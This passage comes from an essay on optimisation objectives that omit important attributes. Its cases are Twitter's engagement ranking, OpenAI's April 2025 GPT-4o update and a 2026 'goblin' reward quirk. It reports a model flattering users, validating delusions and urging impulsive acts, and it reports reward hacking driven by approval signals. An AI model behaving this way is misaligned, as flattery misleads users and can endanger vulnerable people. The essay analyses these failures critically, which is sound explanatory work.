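In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. People may do either without being glad they saw the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the top ten posts from each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post. The table shows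 how the ranked posts differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

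Users judged the ranked feed slightly better than the chronological one overall, but worse for politics. This is much milder than the outcome in the four-attribute recommendation model, where the omitted attributes fall to their floors. A real feed chooses among posts that other people have written, and it does not come close to optimising its objective completely.

Milli and colleagues tested a correction only by simulation. They re-ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by whether the user said they wanted to see posts like them, which reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. But nearly all the hostility it removed was attacks on the user's own side, and the new ranking also showed fewer posts from the other side. Users' stated preferences had therefore left something out too. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility greatly reduced hostility without showing users more posts from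 their own side. The simulation can't show what a full feed would look like, because it had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement.

It is also unclear how much lasting harm the ranking does. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility. But such an experiment misses any harm caused by writers learning that angry posts get more attention.

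Newer evidence suggests the mismatch has persisted. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024. They scored posts on 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared them with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

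Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this, though they haven't tested the explanation causally. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the explanation is right, the algorithm treats angry replies as approval, and the problem is a misinterpreted attribute as well as a missing one.

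Whether the feed's objective is a mistake depends on whose objectives count. In Twitter's experiments, the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, which is what a company that sells advertising wants.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

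The mechanism resembles double counting. OpenAI already considered users' approval, and the new signal increased its weight relative to everything else. Approval leaves out later effects on the user. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

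OpenAI's tests had the same gap, since none of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. A model that flatters people will do well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it. By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

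OpenAI's account doesn't measure the harm, although OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The New York Times looked for harm in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.

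Those cases don't measure the effect of the April update, because OpenAI's executives had already received worrying emails from users in March, and we can't tell from a list of crises how many ChatGPT caused. But they make the correction look less complete, because OpenAI restored the March version, which was also sycophantic. The investigation also found that the update had won its A/B test because people came back more often, and that return rates had become a key measure of success at the company. If so, the managers' objective left out the same attribute as the model's.

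The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that an A/B test supplies only about one bit of information per proposed update, so it optimises a model weakly. Training on the ratings themselves optimises it more strongly, but this version was fully available for only a few days. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what years of optimising for approval would do.

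### Goblins

A case from 2026 did trivial harm, but its cause is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the rise to the reward for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward didn't apply.

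One goblin in an answer can be charming. The problem was repetition across answers, which a reward that scores each answer separately can't penalise. In that sense the reward left out variety, which makes this a very small version of Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. But OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded creature words, so this isn't a pure case of omission, and the hospital algorithm remains the clearer example.

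This took longer to correct than the flattery. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning them. The theory of updating an objective at intervals assumes that a new objective takes effect before much more damage occurs. Here the old objective still affected the next model, probably in part through training data that earlier models had written.

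### What the record leaves out

The GPT-4o update suggests that people can notice an omission, fix it and limit the loss when conditions are favorable. Ordinary users could see the flattery within days, OpenAI had an older version ready, and public complaints gave it a strong reason to act. The hospital patients had none of these advantages. No patient could see that a healthier person with the same score had got a nurse, and it took outside researchers with unusually good data to find the pattern. For the Twitter feed, the correction has only been simulated.

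Rare harms are especially easy to miss because a small test probably won't include one. If a model did serious harm in one in 100,000 conversations, and 500 million people each had one conversation a week, there would be 5,000 cases a week, and some of those users might still give a thumbs-up. People who become isolated or deluded over several months may never connect this with a reward signal, so such harms could be common and still be absent from the record.

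The record is also biased in the other direction, toward harmful omissions. Experiments by Bond and colleagues suggest that most lists of objectives are incomplete, so most deployed objectives probably are too, but people rarely report omissions that do no harm. We therefore can't tell from incidents what fraction of omissions are harmful, or how harmful the typical one is.

Companies also control much of the evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out which examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour the company would disclose, and came with six reports. This is better than waiting for journalists to uncover such behaviour, but the framework is voluntary and OpenAI decides what qualifies.

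Even in a well-documented incident, it is hard to separate the effect of the omission from other causes. Only Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a system with a different target while keeping the data and method the same. OpenAI's April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account doesn't include a test that removes each change individually, so the thumbs-up signal is a plausible main cause but not an established one.

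In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy because it relentlessly optimizes imperfect metrics such as approval, engagement and task completion. The flattery fits this explanation well. He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. The second remedy seems stronger, because a simpler metric may omit even more. The hospital algorithm had a simple metric and a narrow domain, and it still left out need. Its narrow domain did limit the damage, since it could only rank patients and couldn't make them cheaper to treat.
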